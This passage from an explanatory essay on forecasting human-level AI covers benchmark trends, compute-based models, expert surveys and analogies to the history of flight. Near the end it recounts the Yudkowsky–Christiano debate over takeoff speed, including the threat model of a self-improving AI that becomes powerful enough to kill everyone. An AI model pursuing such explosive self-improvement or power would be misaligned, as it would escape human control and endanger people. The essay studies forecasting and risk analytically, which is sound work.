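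This model's forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until early July 2026, then levels off. The foundation's claim that the new models effectively debunked the paper is therefore too strong. METR's measurements may not soon show which forecast is right, because its tasks are too short to measure the best systems reliably. Epoch AI's later update still showed the capabilities index rising by a steady 14 points a year, but the index measures something different from task length.

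Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible but wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were. Their own S-curve held up less well than the exponential they criticised, at least over the next few months.

### Abilities without a trend line

All of these curves track abilities that somebody chose to measure. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI systems could and could not do. Erdil points out that it contains no question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among the most prominent abilities of AI by 2025. Ng was describing current technology for managers, not predicting its future, but a forecaster who extrapolated progress on every item in the table would have missed most of what made AI important nine years later.

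Other writers did base their forecasts on what AI could do at the time. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in 2013 that what computers can do depends on programmers' ability to write suitable rules. AlexNet had learned to recognise images without such rules the year before. Later in the decade, economists began to describe AI as a cheap source of predictions, which fit the systems of the time but not those that soon produced essays and pictures. Erdil thinks that people who see AI mainly as a better chatbot or image generator are making the same mistake. He still considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do fairly well.

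The metrics that now show regular growth did not exist in 2016. METR first published its plot in March 2025 and filled in the earlier years by testing old models. Its series starts with a 2019 model that could do tasks that take people about 2 seconds. A forecaster in 2019 could in principle have run the same tests, but would have needed a reason to choose software tasks and to time people doing them. The smooth curve was much easier to find once AI systems had become useful programmers.

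Even where a metric exists, early scores can be close to useless for forecasting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which a system has to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model scored 30.2% on 24 July, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% on 3 September.

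In March, a forecaster had one score near zero and no trend. By late July there were two scores, and the forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through them gives about 40% for early September, and an exponential gives an impossible score above 100%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives between 60% and 68%, depending on the exact date of the first score. Two points are very little to go on, but it helps that a test scored in percentages has a known ceiling. A forecaster fitting an S-curve to METR's task lengths has to guess the ceiling.

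The September result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model remembers. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which allows a fair comparison with other models, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. On a graph with the earlier scores, the 99.9% would have made a change of harness look like another leap in the model's ability.

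## How forecasts of human-level AI allow for a new paradigm

Researchers who accept the recent trends in AI still disagree about where those trends lead. Some expect language models to reach human-level AI, which many forecasters call artificial general intelligence (AGI), through roughly the same kinds of improvements as today. Others think language models lack something that only a new paradigm can provide. Every forecast of human-level AI depends, explicitly or implicitly, on whether a new paradigm is needed.

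### The dispute over language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known sceptic. In October 2026 he told a conference in Seoul that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, puts his view more bluntly, saying he considers language models a dead end.

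LeCun left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. Its "world models" learn to predict a simplified description of an environment's next state instead of every detail, such as each pixel of a video. LeCun has a commercial interest in this approach, just as the companies that sell language models have one in theirs.

Sceptics disagree about how much of the current paradigm needs replacing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects the first AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

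Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has a different objection. Someone who builds a new company or software system gradually learns hundreds of connected facts about it that appear nowhere on the internet. A language model has to hold such facts in its context window, the text it can work with at one time. Byrnes expects models to do worse as a task requires more of these facts.

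On the other side, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took readers' questions on Astral Codex Ten after the first reasoning models came out. According to one reply, the claim of fundamental limits had taken "repeated hits" because language models had turned out to be able to generalise, reason and plan ahead, though there were good objections about the speed of progress and the unevenness of the models' abilities. Another reader was unconvinced, because the free version of ChatGPT still suggested solutions it had just been told did not work.

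Erdil was between the two camps in 2025. In a podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed why models had improved much faster at mathematics than at carrying out a plan and adjusting it. Anthropic's model Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, though it could probably have told a stuck human player what to do. This evidence is now old, and AI systems have since made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3. Its games also require a system to work out what to do, but they are still much simpler than most jobs.

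The dispute is partly about what counts as human-level AI. LeCun's objection concerns the physical world, but some definitions cover only work that people could do at a desk. A language model might meet such a definition and still be unable to run a factory. Byrnes's objection is more serious for forecasts that use such a definition, because office work involves many facts that are not on the internet.

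### A missing step or a second route

A new paradigm can move the forecast date in either direction. If human-level AI requires one, waiting for it makes the date later. If present methods would eventually succeed, a new paradigm offers a second route and can only make the date earlier.

Suppose that present methods, if they can reach human-level AI at all, have a 30% chance of doing so by 2035. Suppose also that a new paradigm has an independent 20% chance of getting there by then. If both routes are open, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

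1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 44%

The chance is 20% if only the new paradigm can work. A forecaster who finds the two views equally likely should say 32%. These inputs are invented. Published forecasts often give only the final number, so readers cannot tell whether the forecaster thought a new paradigm would help or was necessary.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters have often avoided predicting which method will produce human-level AI by estimating how much computation it needs. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029. As Erdil recounts, the economist Robin Hanson instead asked AI experts in 2012 how far the field had come towards human abilities over the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, human-level AI was at least a century away. Kurzweil assumed that suitable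 methods would exist once the hardware did, while Hanson assumed that progress would continue at its past rate.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report combined estimates about the brain with measured trends. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses, or anchors. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the system had to plan. Another was based on all the computation performed by animal brains during evolution.

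Cotra then forecast "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If it grows at a constant rate:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

In this model, a new algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute, just as doubling the hardware would. Cotra also considered the chance of a "breakthrough" that would make an otherwise impossible training project feasible, but a forecaster can't measure that chance from past data.

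Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s, which now looks too late to many forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander argues that most of the model was right but that it badly underestimated one number. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which used data from Epoch AI, it actually grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, instead of rising by 30%. On a logarithmic scale, its share of the error was:

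log(3.0 / 1.3) / log(10.7 / 3.6) ≈ 77%

The gap in the model was a factor of about 10^12. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in about 12, or by 2032 if counted from 2020. Crox made a fuller calculation by putting the corrected numbers into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which moved its date from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of progress since AlexNet, which implied that algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. She lowered this estimate because researchers can work directly on efficiency for a simple benchmark, but nobody could yet do so for human-level AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects newer estimates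 for language models. They range from about 2.8-fold progress a year, which halves the computation needed every 8 months, to fourfold, a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

These faster rates may already include the gains from a past change of method. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. A forecaster who extends the rate is therefore extending an envelope curve and assuming that researchers will keep finding methods as valuable as the transformer.

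Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had objected that some paradigm shift would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and that a term for algorithmic progress could not account for it. Alexander likens such a shift to the change in aviation between 1900 and 1920. He thinks none has happened in AI since the report. Reasoning models visibly bent one trend, but he doesn't consider that change large enough. The figures from the previous section support him. If reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, it equaled about one year of growth in effective compute.

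Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, because if deep learning took until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. This treats a new paradigm as a second route to AGI, alongside deep learning. Alexander says that so far deep learning has improved faster than expected, so Yudkowsky looks right that Cotra's forecast was too late, even though no new paradigm has appeared.

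Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more practical criticism that Cotra used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that changed over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical. Using ranges would have made fast progress less surprising, though it would not have predicted any particular discovery.

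In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten review, one reader suspected that prevailing opinion had determined Cotra's forecast. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the reader suggested, she might have adjusted other numbers to keep the date reasonable. Someone replied that she had almost no other study of algorithmic progress to choose from. The first reader answered that her later revision had shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so the model left room for judgement. The exchange doesn't establish whether opinion determined the forecast, but a forecaster with uncertain inputs can easily reject answers that look absurd, as an airplane forecast might have in 1900.

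### A search for the brain's algorithm

In March 2025 Erdil tried to estimate the chance of finding the missing method itself. The human brain shows that a suitable algorithm exists. By his figures, it performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30. Learning as efficiently as a person therefore takes about:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

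AI companies had been using more than that to train their largest models for about two years. They also had enough computing power to run a brain-sized system, and enough data for most tasks. Erdil concluded that what they lacked was an algorithm as good as the brain's. The size of the human genome suggests that such an algorithm would take up far less than 100 megabytes. Evolution produced it using far fewer than 10^45 operations, a ceiling he derived from thermodynamics.

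Erdil did not know how much computation people would need to find the algorithm. He assumed that the answer was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the total spent so far and 10^45. He put the total so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations and expected it to grow about a thousandfold, or by three orders of magnitude, by 2030. Starting from 10^30, the chance of success by then is:

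3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong. Starting from 10^26 instead gives 3/19, or 16%, which halves to 8%. Four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about past compute use therefore make little difference to the estimate.

The assumption of an even spread matters much more. If the probability instead starts at zero at 10^30 and rises in a straight line towards 10^45, the first three orders of magnitude contain only (3/15)², or 4%, of the total. If it falls in a straight line to zero at 10^45, they contain 36%. Halving these figures gives 2% and 18%.

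Researchers can reason about algorithms and copy good ideas, while evolution searched blindly, so people may need far less computation than evolution did. But most of the computation that companies pay for goes into training and running variants of one method. If only a small part of it tests new kinds of algorithm, the search is slower than Erdil's total implies.

The estimate also needs updating as the search goes on. If the total has grown steadily since March 2025, it had risen by about one order of magnitude by October 2026. The search has not yet succeeded, and two of the remaining 14 orders of magnitude are expected by 2030. That lowers the estimate from 20% to 14%, or to 7% after halving.

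Erdil considered his 10% estimate conservative. Companies can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation, and he expected them to do this for the first human-level systems. He thought that accounting for this would raise the chance significantly, but did not say by how much.

In the podcast with Barnett, Erdil gave a median of about 30 years for an AI system that could do any job people could in principle do remotely, down from 40 years in November 2023. This is compatible with his 10% if growth in computation slows sharply. If the probability is spread evenly from 10^30, before any halving, a 50% chance of success requires total computation to grow by 7.5 orders of magnitude. After the first three, the other 4.5 would take until 2055 if total computation then grew by about 50% a year.

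### The Lindy rule applied to AI

In May 2026 Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that even a forecaster who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should not assume it is far away. He used the Lindy rule, under which the median wait for the next advance equals the time since the last comparable one. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance was nine years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, it was 16 years.

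The rule gives a 25% chance of a change within a third of the time elapsed:

t / (t + a) = 1/4, so t = a / 3

That means three years on the transformer clock and about five on the deep learning clock. Alexander notes that many people who expect language models alone to reach AGI have similar dates in mind.

As with the airplane, the result depends on the starting event. The next table adds two other starting events from his list of landmarks, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network) and the arrival of reasoning models.

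| Starting event | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance by | Median date | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |

The choice of start date is less arbitrary than it looks, because a sceptic can base it on their own argument. Someone who thinks AI took a wrong turn at the transformer should start in 2017, and someone who thinks deep learning itself is inadequate should start in 2010 or earlier. Marcus, who wants something in addition to deep learning, could reasonably choose a much older date.

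The table also gives dates for a change of a certain size, not for AGI, and the next paradigm might not be the one that AGI needs. If it had a 50% chance of being enough, the 25% chance by 2029 would fall to 12.5% for AGI, even if companies could use the new paradigm immediately.

Forecasts of human-level AI might not be able to allow for a new paradigm, because one can take years to develop. The transformer appeared in 2017, but ChatGPT came only in 2022. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those five years building larger systems, which now exist, so a new paradigm could develop faster. This is plausible for a method that runs well on present chips and learns from present data, but a method that needed robots to collect its data would take longer.

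Alexander regards the rule's dates as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers is growing rapidly and AI systems will increasingly help them. If research effort has grown by about 22% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the next three years will contain about as much effort as the past nine. Applying the rule to effort instead of years then raises the chance of a new paradigm by 2029 from 25% to about 50%. But much of the added effort goes into improving language models, and only some of it is likely to help find a replacement for them.

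### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

In the same essay, Alexander makes the stronger claim that extending the present trend gives the best forecast even if language models eventually fail, because a new paradigm would probably start where they stopped and progress at the same rate. As long as making language models larger keeps improving them, companies have little reason to risk anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about.

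Competition partly supports the first half of this claim. A company has little reason to replace its best model with a worse one, so a new method usually enters the record only when it matches or beats the old method. Jets, for example, entered the airspeed record close to its existing trend. But a new method can enter far above the old level, as the airplane did in the record for Atlantic crossings.

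Competition between paradigms doesn't guarantee that the new one will progress at the same rate as the old one. The trend in transatlantic bandwidth continued after the change from copper to fibre, but progress in superconductors became much faster after the discovery of 1987, as did progress in AI after reasoning models arrived. Extending the old rate is a reasonable central guess for AI, but these cases justify a wide range around it, mostly towards faster progress.

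The wait is harder to defend. Gas-discharge lighting and the airspeed record both stagnated for far longer than a few months. Alexander's own Lindy estimate also implies more than a few months. Suppose language models stop improving in 2028. On the transformer clock, the chance that a new paradigm has arrived by then is:

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

If it has not arrived, 11 years will have passed since the transformer, and the rule gives a median of 11 more.

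Alexander could answer that companies have not been looking seriously, since language models still work. A stall would make them search much harder, and they might succeed quickly. But then we can learn little from the nine years since 2017 about how hard a new paradigm is to find, and the Lindy estimate loses most of its basis. The confusion would end within a few months only if one of the known alternatives is good enough, and LeCun and his critics disagree about whether one is.

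### A model built from trends

The AI Futures Project publishes one of the most detailed current forecasting models. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, a system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is narrower than AGI, but the group also forecasts a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

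The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project extends three trends to estimate when the first milestone will arrive. They are METR's task lengths, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version of the uplift method, the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

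Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the present uplift is 2, that the target is 20, and that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, the uplift would reach the target in about 21 months, around May 2028. His lower bound for the present uplift, 1.04, would move the date to about spring 2030. If the uplift were already 4, as Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey, and the excess doubled every three and a half months, the date would be about mid-2027.

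None of the three trends has a separate term for a paradigm shift. The fuller model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, because the group considers a permanent human advantage unrealistic. If LeCun or Byrnes is right, present methods might stop short of that. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then:

uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

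An uplift of 2 means AI does half of the work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. If present methods could never do more than 90%, the uplift would never pass 10, and nobody could see this limit in the data while the uplift was still 2. A reader similarly objected to the update, arguing that no speed-up of human programmers can show that AI will be able to work without them.

Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that the three methods give similar dates. The agreement protects against a mistake in any one series, but it is much weaker evidence that no new paradigm is needed, because all three trends come from the same language models and would probably slow down together.

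The forecasters adjust the model's results to allow for the unknown. Eli Lifland moves his dates later because the model may contain mistakes and a data shortage might slow progress. Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. His reasons include "unknown unknowns". A missing paradigm might be one of these, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

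In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the August update, the group's forecasts have since become slightly earlier. They are now explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays from government policy.

### A panel of experts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI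 Timelines* (2026) asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Dropping the assumption makes these forecasts more cautious. If one person held all the median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be:

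0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

An even chance would come only in about 2057 or 2058, if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 | not yet stated |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | fastest feasible development |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | median 2050 | it happens before 2100 |
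| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | median 2047 | it happens before 2100 |

The two-decade difference between the groups therefore arises partly because they use different definitions. A system might replace programmers at one company long before it outperforms lawyers, accountants and managers at an acceptable price.

The panel's AGI question has no separate term for a new paradigm either, so each panelist decides whether language models are enough and, if not, how long an alternative would take. The survey separately covered what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but a median date cannot show how those factors affected each answer. Opinions also vary widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's questions,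 and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

Some evidence suggests that panels of this kind are too cautious about present methods. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had nearly reached the forecast level with more than seven months of the year left. Both results concern measures that already had a trend, so they give some reason to expect faster progress from language models than the panel does. They are much weaker evidence about how long a new paradigm would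 take if language models turned out not to be enough.

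## How far the airplane comparison carries over to AI

Published forecasts of human-level AI depend on judgements that no trend can settle. People often defend those judgements by comparing AI to flight, but different people draw opposite lessons from it.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

Rodney Brooks (2020), a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, uses the history of flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and deep learning to the arrival of an engine light enough for powered flight. He likens the AI of 2020 to the airplanes of 1910, which were dangerous but went on to transform war, trade and travel. He compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which a century of better airplanes would not make possible because rockets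 work on different principles.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. Among planets of the same density, the speed needed to reach orbit is proportional to the diameter, and the fuel needed rises exponentially with that speed:

launch mass / mass reaching orbit = e^(orbital speed / exhaust speed)

Orbital speed on Earth is about 7.9 km/s, and a good chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at about 4.4 km/s. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket must therefore have about 6 times as much mass with fuel as without it to reach orbit. On a planet of the same density, the ratio would be 36 if the planet were twice as wide and 1,300 if it were four times as wide. A forecaster who doesn't know the planet's size can say very little about when anyone will leave it.

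Brooks admits that he looked for an analogy after forming his view, so the analogy explains his view but is not evidence for it. A reader of the essay objected that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but plenty between today's AI and human-level AI. Those useful systems could pay for some of the work on a new approach, though they could also encourage people to keep extending current ones.

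Brooks was still sceptical in the summer of 2026. He reviewed his remaining forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and he expects no robot to seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048 or to understand people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that a new research idea usually needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that neural networks took about sixty. This suggests a wait of at least a decade if nobody has yet had the idea for AI's rocket, though much of the wait may already be over if somebody had it ten years ago.

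Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, once accepted a similar analogy, in which people try to reach the Moon with taller towers, then balloons, and finally rockets. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) explains why he gave it up. Physical laws show why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon, but no known law sets such a limit for language models. Sceptics have proposed limits that seemed plausible, and models have passed several of them. Carlini himself was once fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it now and agree to change their mind if a model passes it.

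Carlini still expects something fundamental to get in the way of language models, but he has no idea what. In March 2025 he would not have been surprised if, within three to five years, models did most economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He was about to join Anthropic, so he had some interest in the outcome, but he still considered modest progress plausible.

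Carlini's example of disappointment is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about 40-fold in seven years, from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4%. It halved over the next five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Carlini thinks an observer in the 1960s could not have foreseen this. The observer could have known, however, that the growth had to stop, because at the same rate NASA would have taken the entire budget by about 1971. Spending on AI has a similar ceiling. By Carlini's figures, the most expensive language model cost tens of thousands of dollars to train in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. Ten more years at that rate would bring the cost to tens of trillions, roughly the annual output of the United States.

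In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, used flight to argue that human-level AI might be fairly close. He imagined a late nineteenth-century argument in which one person expects flying machines soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The other objects that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took an enormous number of generations to produce them. The objector is right about birds but wrong to doubt the forecast.

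Kokotajlo thinks many arguments about the brain make the same mistake. Evolution produces complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even when a simple, wasteful one would do. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and could hardly fit through the birth canal, so natural selection favored clever shortcuts that engineers may not need. The brain would therefore look much the same whether or not a large, simple neural network could match it. The likelihood ratio is close to one, so the brain's complexity should hardly change a forecast.

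To revive the objection, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that researchers won't find it soon after they can build large enough networks. Kokotajlo's best candidate for such a property is the ability to learn from little data. He found that argument respectable but unproven, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible one about control in flight.

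Kokotajlo's historical evidence is weaker than this reasoning. An assistant plotted the power-to-weight ratio of old engines, and the Wrights flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. But the Wrights believed that engines designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough, and one first flight can't show who was right. The data also had gaps, and many of the steam engine figures included the weight of a whole locomotive, which made the engines look less powerful for their weight than they were. Kokotajlo called the precedent weak evidence.

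It is also hard to say when AI reaches the equivalent of bird muscle. Kokotajlo's milestone was enough computing power to train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. If that takes 10^24 operations, as Erdil estimated, companies passed the milestone around 2023. But Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, and under other definitions companies may not have reached it yet.

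### What the Flyer changed, and when

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about the Wright Flyer in September 2021, but their main dispute was about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until an AI became powerful enough to kill everyone.

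In their first exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether a slightly worse version of a technology has a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky said it often has almost none. The Wrights had built prototypes before the Flyer, but none "that flew but 80% slower". This is true of powered flight, but their 1902 glider had already flown more than 600 feet under full control, five times as far as the first powered flight. The jump therefore looks smaller if progress is measured by control.

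In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky a week later, Christiano said that people had to make the Flyer "much better before it's important". As they improved it, aviation became an industry, with more people and steadier progress. He thought the low value of the first airplanes also explained why so few people had tried to build one.

Yudkowsky was thinking of a metric such as whether a machine can fly at all, and Christiano of one such as economic value. Flight gives a different answer for each metric:

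| Metric | What happened | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, powered flight | none before 17 December 1903, then four flights that day | sudden |
| Distance flown | 260 m in 1903, 38 km in 1905, 1,021 km in 1913 | fast but gradual |
| Fastest Atlantic crossing | unaffected by airplanes until 1919 | delayed, then sudden |
| War | major effect within two decades | fairly fast |
| World economy | over 50 years of large-scale use | gradual |

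The last two rows come from Brooks, the one on war from *An Analogy For The State Of AI* and the one on the economy from *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. They support Christiano's view of the economy, but Yudkowsky cared more about what a single AI system could do than about world output. War may be the better comparison for that concern, and airplanes changed war much sooner than they changed the economy.

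The Flyer can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because it could not help anyone build a better airplane. Yudkowsky suggested that the first dangerous AI might resemble a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently when each fission causes 1.001 further fissions instead of 0.999. Christiano answered that a system able to improve itself explosively in a day would probably be preceded by one that could do it in a month, so the slower explosion would happen first.

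Growth above the threshold can still be slow. A reaction that multiplies by 1.001 each round takes about 693 rounds to double. In a bomb, where a round lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, doubling takes about 7 microseconds. If a round of AI research took a month, doubling would take about 58 years. Yudkowsky therefore also needs short rounds or a multiplication factor well above one.

Christiano's gradual change could still be very quick. In one of his examples, AI makes the whole field twice as fast, doubles its speed again after six months, and again after another three. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, the total wait would be:

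6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

In a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether other technologies were relevant. He compared using their base rate to entering a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Human intelligence had already transformed the world once, so he thought forecasters should reason from what intelligence can do. Rohin Shah preferred to start from a base rate of about 5% for a sudden, enormous impact, and to raise it if AI turned out to rely on something as new as nuclear physics had been. He saw no sign of that in 2021. Their disagreement is another version of the dispute over paradigms. The record of ordinary technologies is useful if human-level AI is present AI on a larger scale, but much less reliable if it needs a new principle.

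### Testing the comparison point by point

Birds proved that flight was possible, and brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible. The brain is arguably the better proof, because it already does the work that human-level AI would have to do, and it runs on about 20 watts. Newcomb could object that no bird carried a pilot.

However, an existence proof doesn't show how soon engineers will succeed. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy, and physicists knew early on that they needed high temperature and pressure. But controlling the hot gas turned out to be extremely difficult, and there is still no commercial fusion power station. The best objection to this comparison is that the Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, which engineers can't copy, while companies can build computers as powerful as a brain. That makes fusion a poor match for AI, but fusion still shows that a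 natural example and a short list of key variables don't guarantee quick success.

Flight also had a fairly clear test of success. A machine had to take off with a person aboard, stay up under control and land safely. Forecasters of human-level AI, by contrast, use definitions that range from replacing one company's programmers to outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation. This makes it hard to forecast from past trends. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a forecaster can extend the trend in a measure such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but nobody knows what level of perplexity produces a given ability.

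The lack of a clear test is a serious problem for forecasting when "human-level AI" will arrive, but it matters less for particular tasks, because a forecaster can define a task, measure the success rate over time and extrapolate the trend. The test for flight was also less clear at the time than it seems now, since most French aviators did not accept the Wrights' claims until they saw Wilbur fly in 1908.

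The lack of an agreed requirement is harder to get around. An engineer in 1900 who made pessimistic assumptions about wings and propellers would have overestimated the Flyer's power by a factor of less than three. Estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI differ by many factors of ten. On the other hand, a large error matters less when progress is fast. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate in the 2025 assessment of Cotra's forecast, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only:

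log(1,000) / log(10.7) ≈ 2.9 years

This reply works only while the growth continues and only if enough computation would eventually solve the problem with present methods. In Brooks's analogy, no engine is powerful enough to fly an airplane to the Moon.

Another large difference is the number of people looking for improvements. The Wrights worked almost alone, while AI has many researchers and enormous investment. Christiano expects a crowded field to find the easy improvements quickly, leaving few chances for a small team to jump far ahead. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, largely to a big laboratory entering a field of individual programmers.

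His own figures show how large such a jump can be. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind rated AlphaGo's successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, five years earlier:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

Christiano first suggested about five years. After going through the numbers and allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten and agreed that this was a lot bigger.

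Yudkowsky replied that a large field can still leave important ideas almost unexplored. The Wrights were a tiny part of all the research on travelling machines, and a future AI breakthrough might likewise come from an odd project outside the main area of investment. Bednorz and Müller found high-temperature superconductors in oxides while most of the field was working on alloys, which supports his argument. Whether AI counts as crowded therefore depends on how broadly one defines the field, since far more people are improving language models than trying to replace them.

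AI can also assist with its own research, which airplanes could not do. One AI Futures Project forecaster estimates that it already doubles the speed of programmers at AI companies. Carlini points out that people have used other technologies to build better versions of them. Engineers use computers to design better chips and precise machine tools to make more precise ones. Chips still improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, because each generation was also harder to design and make.

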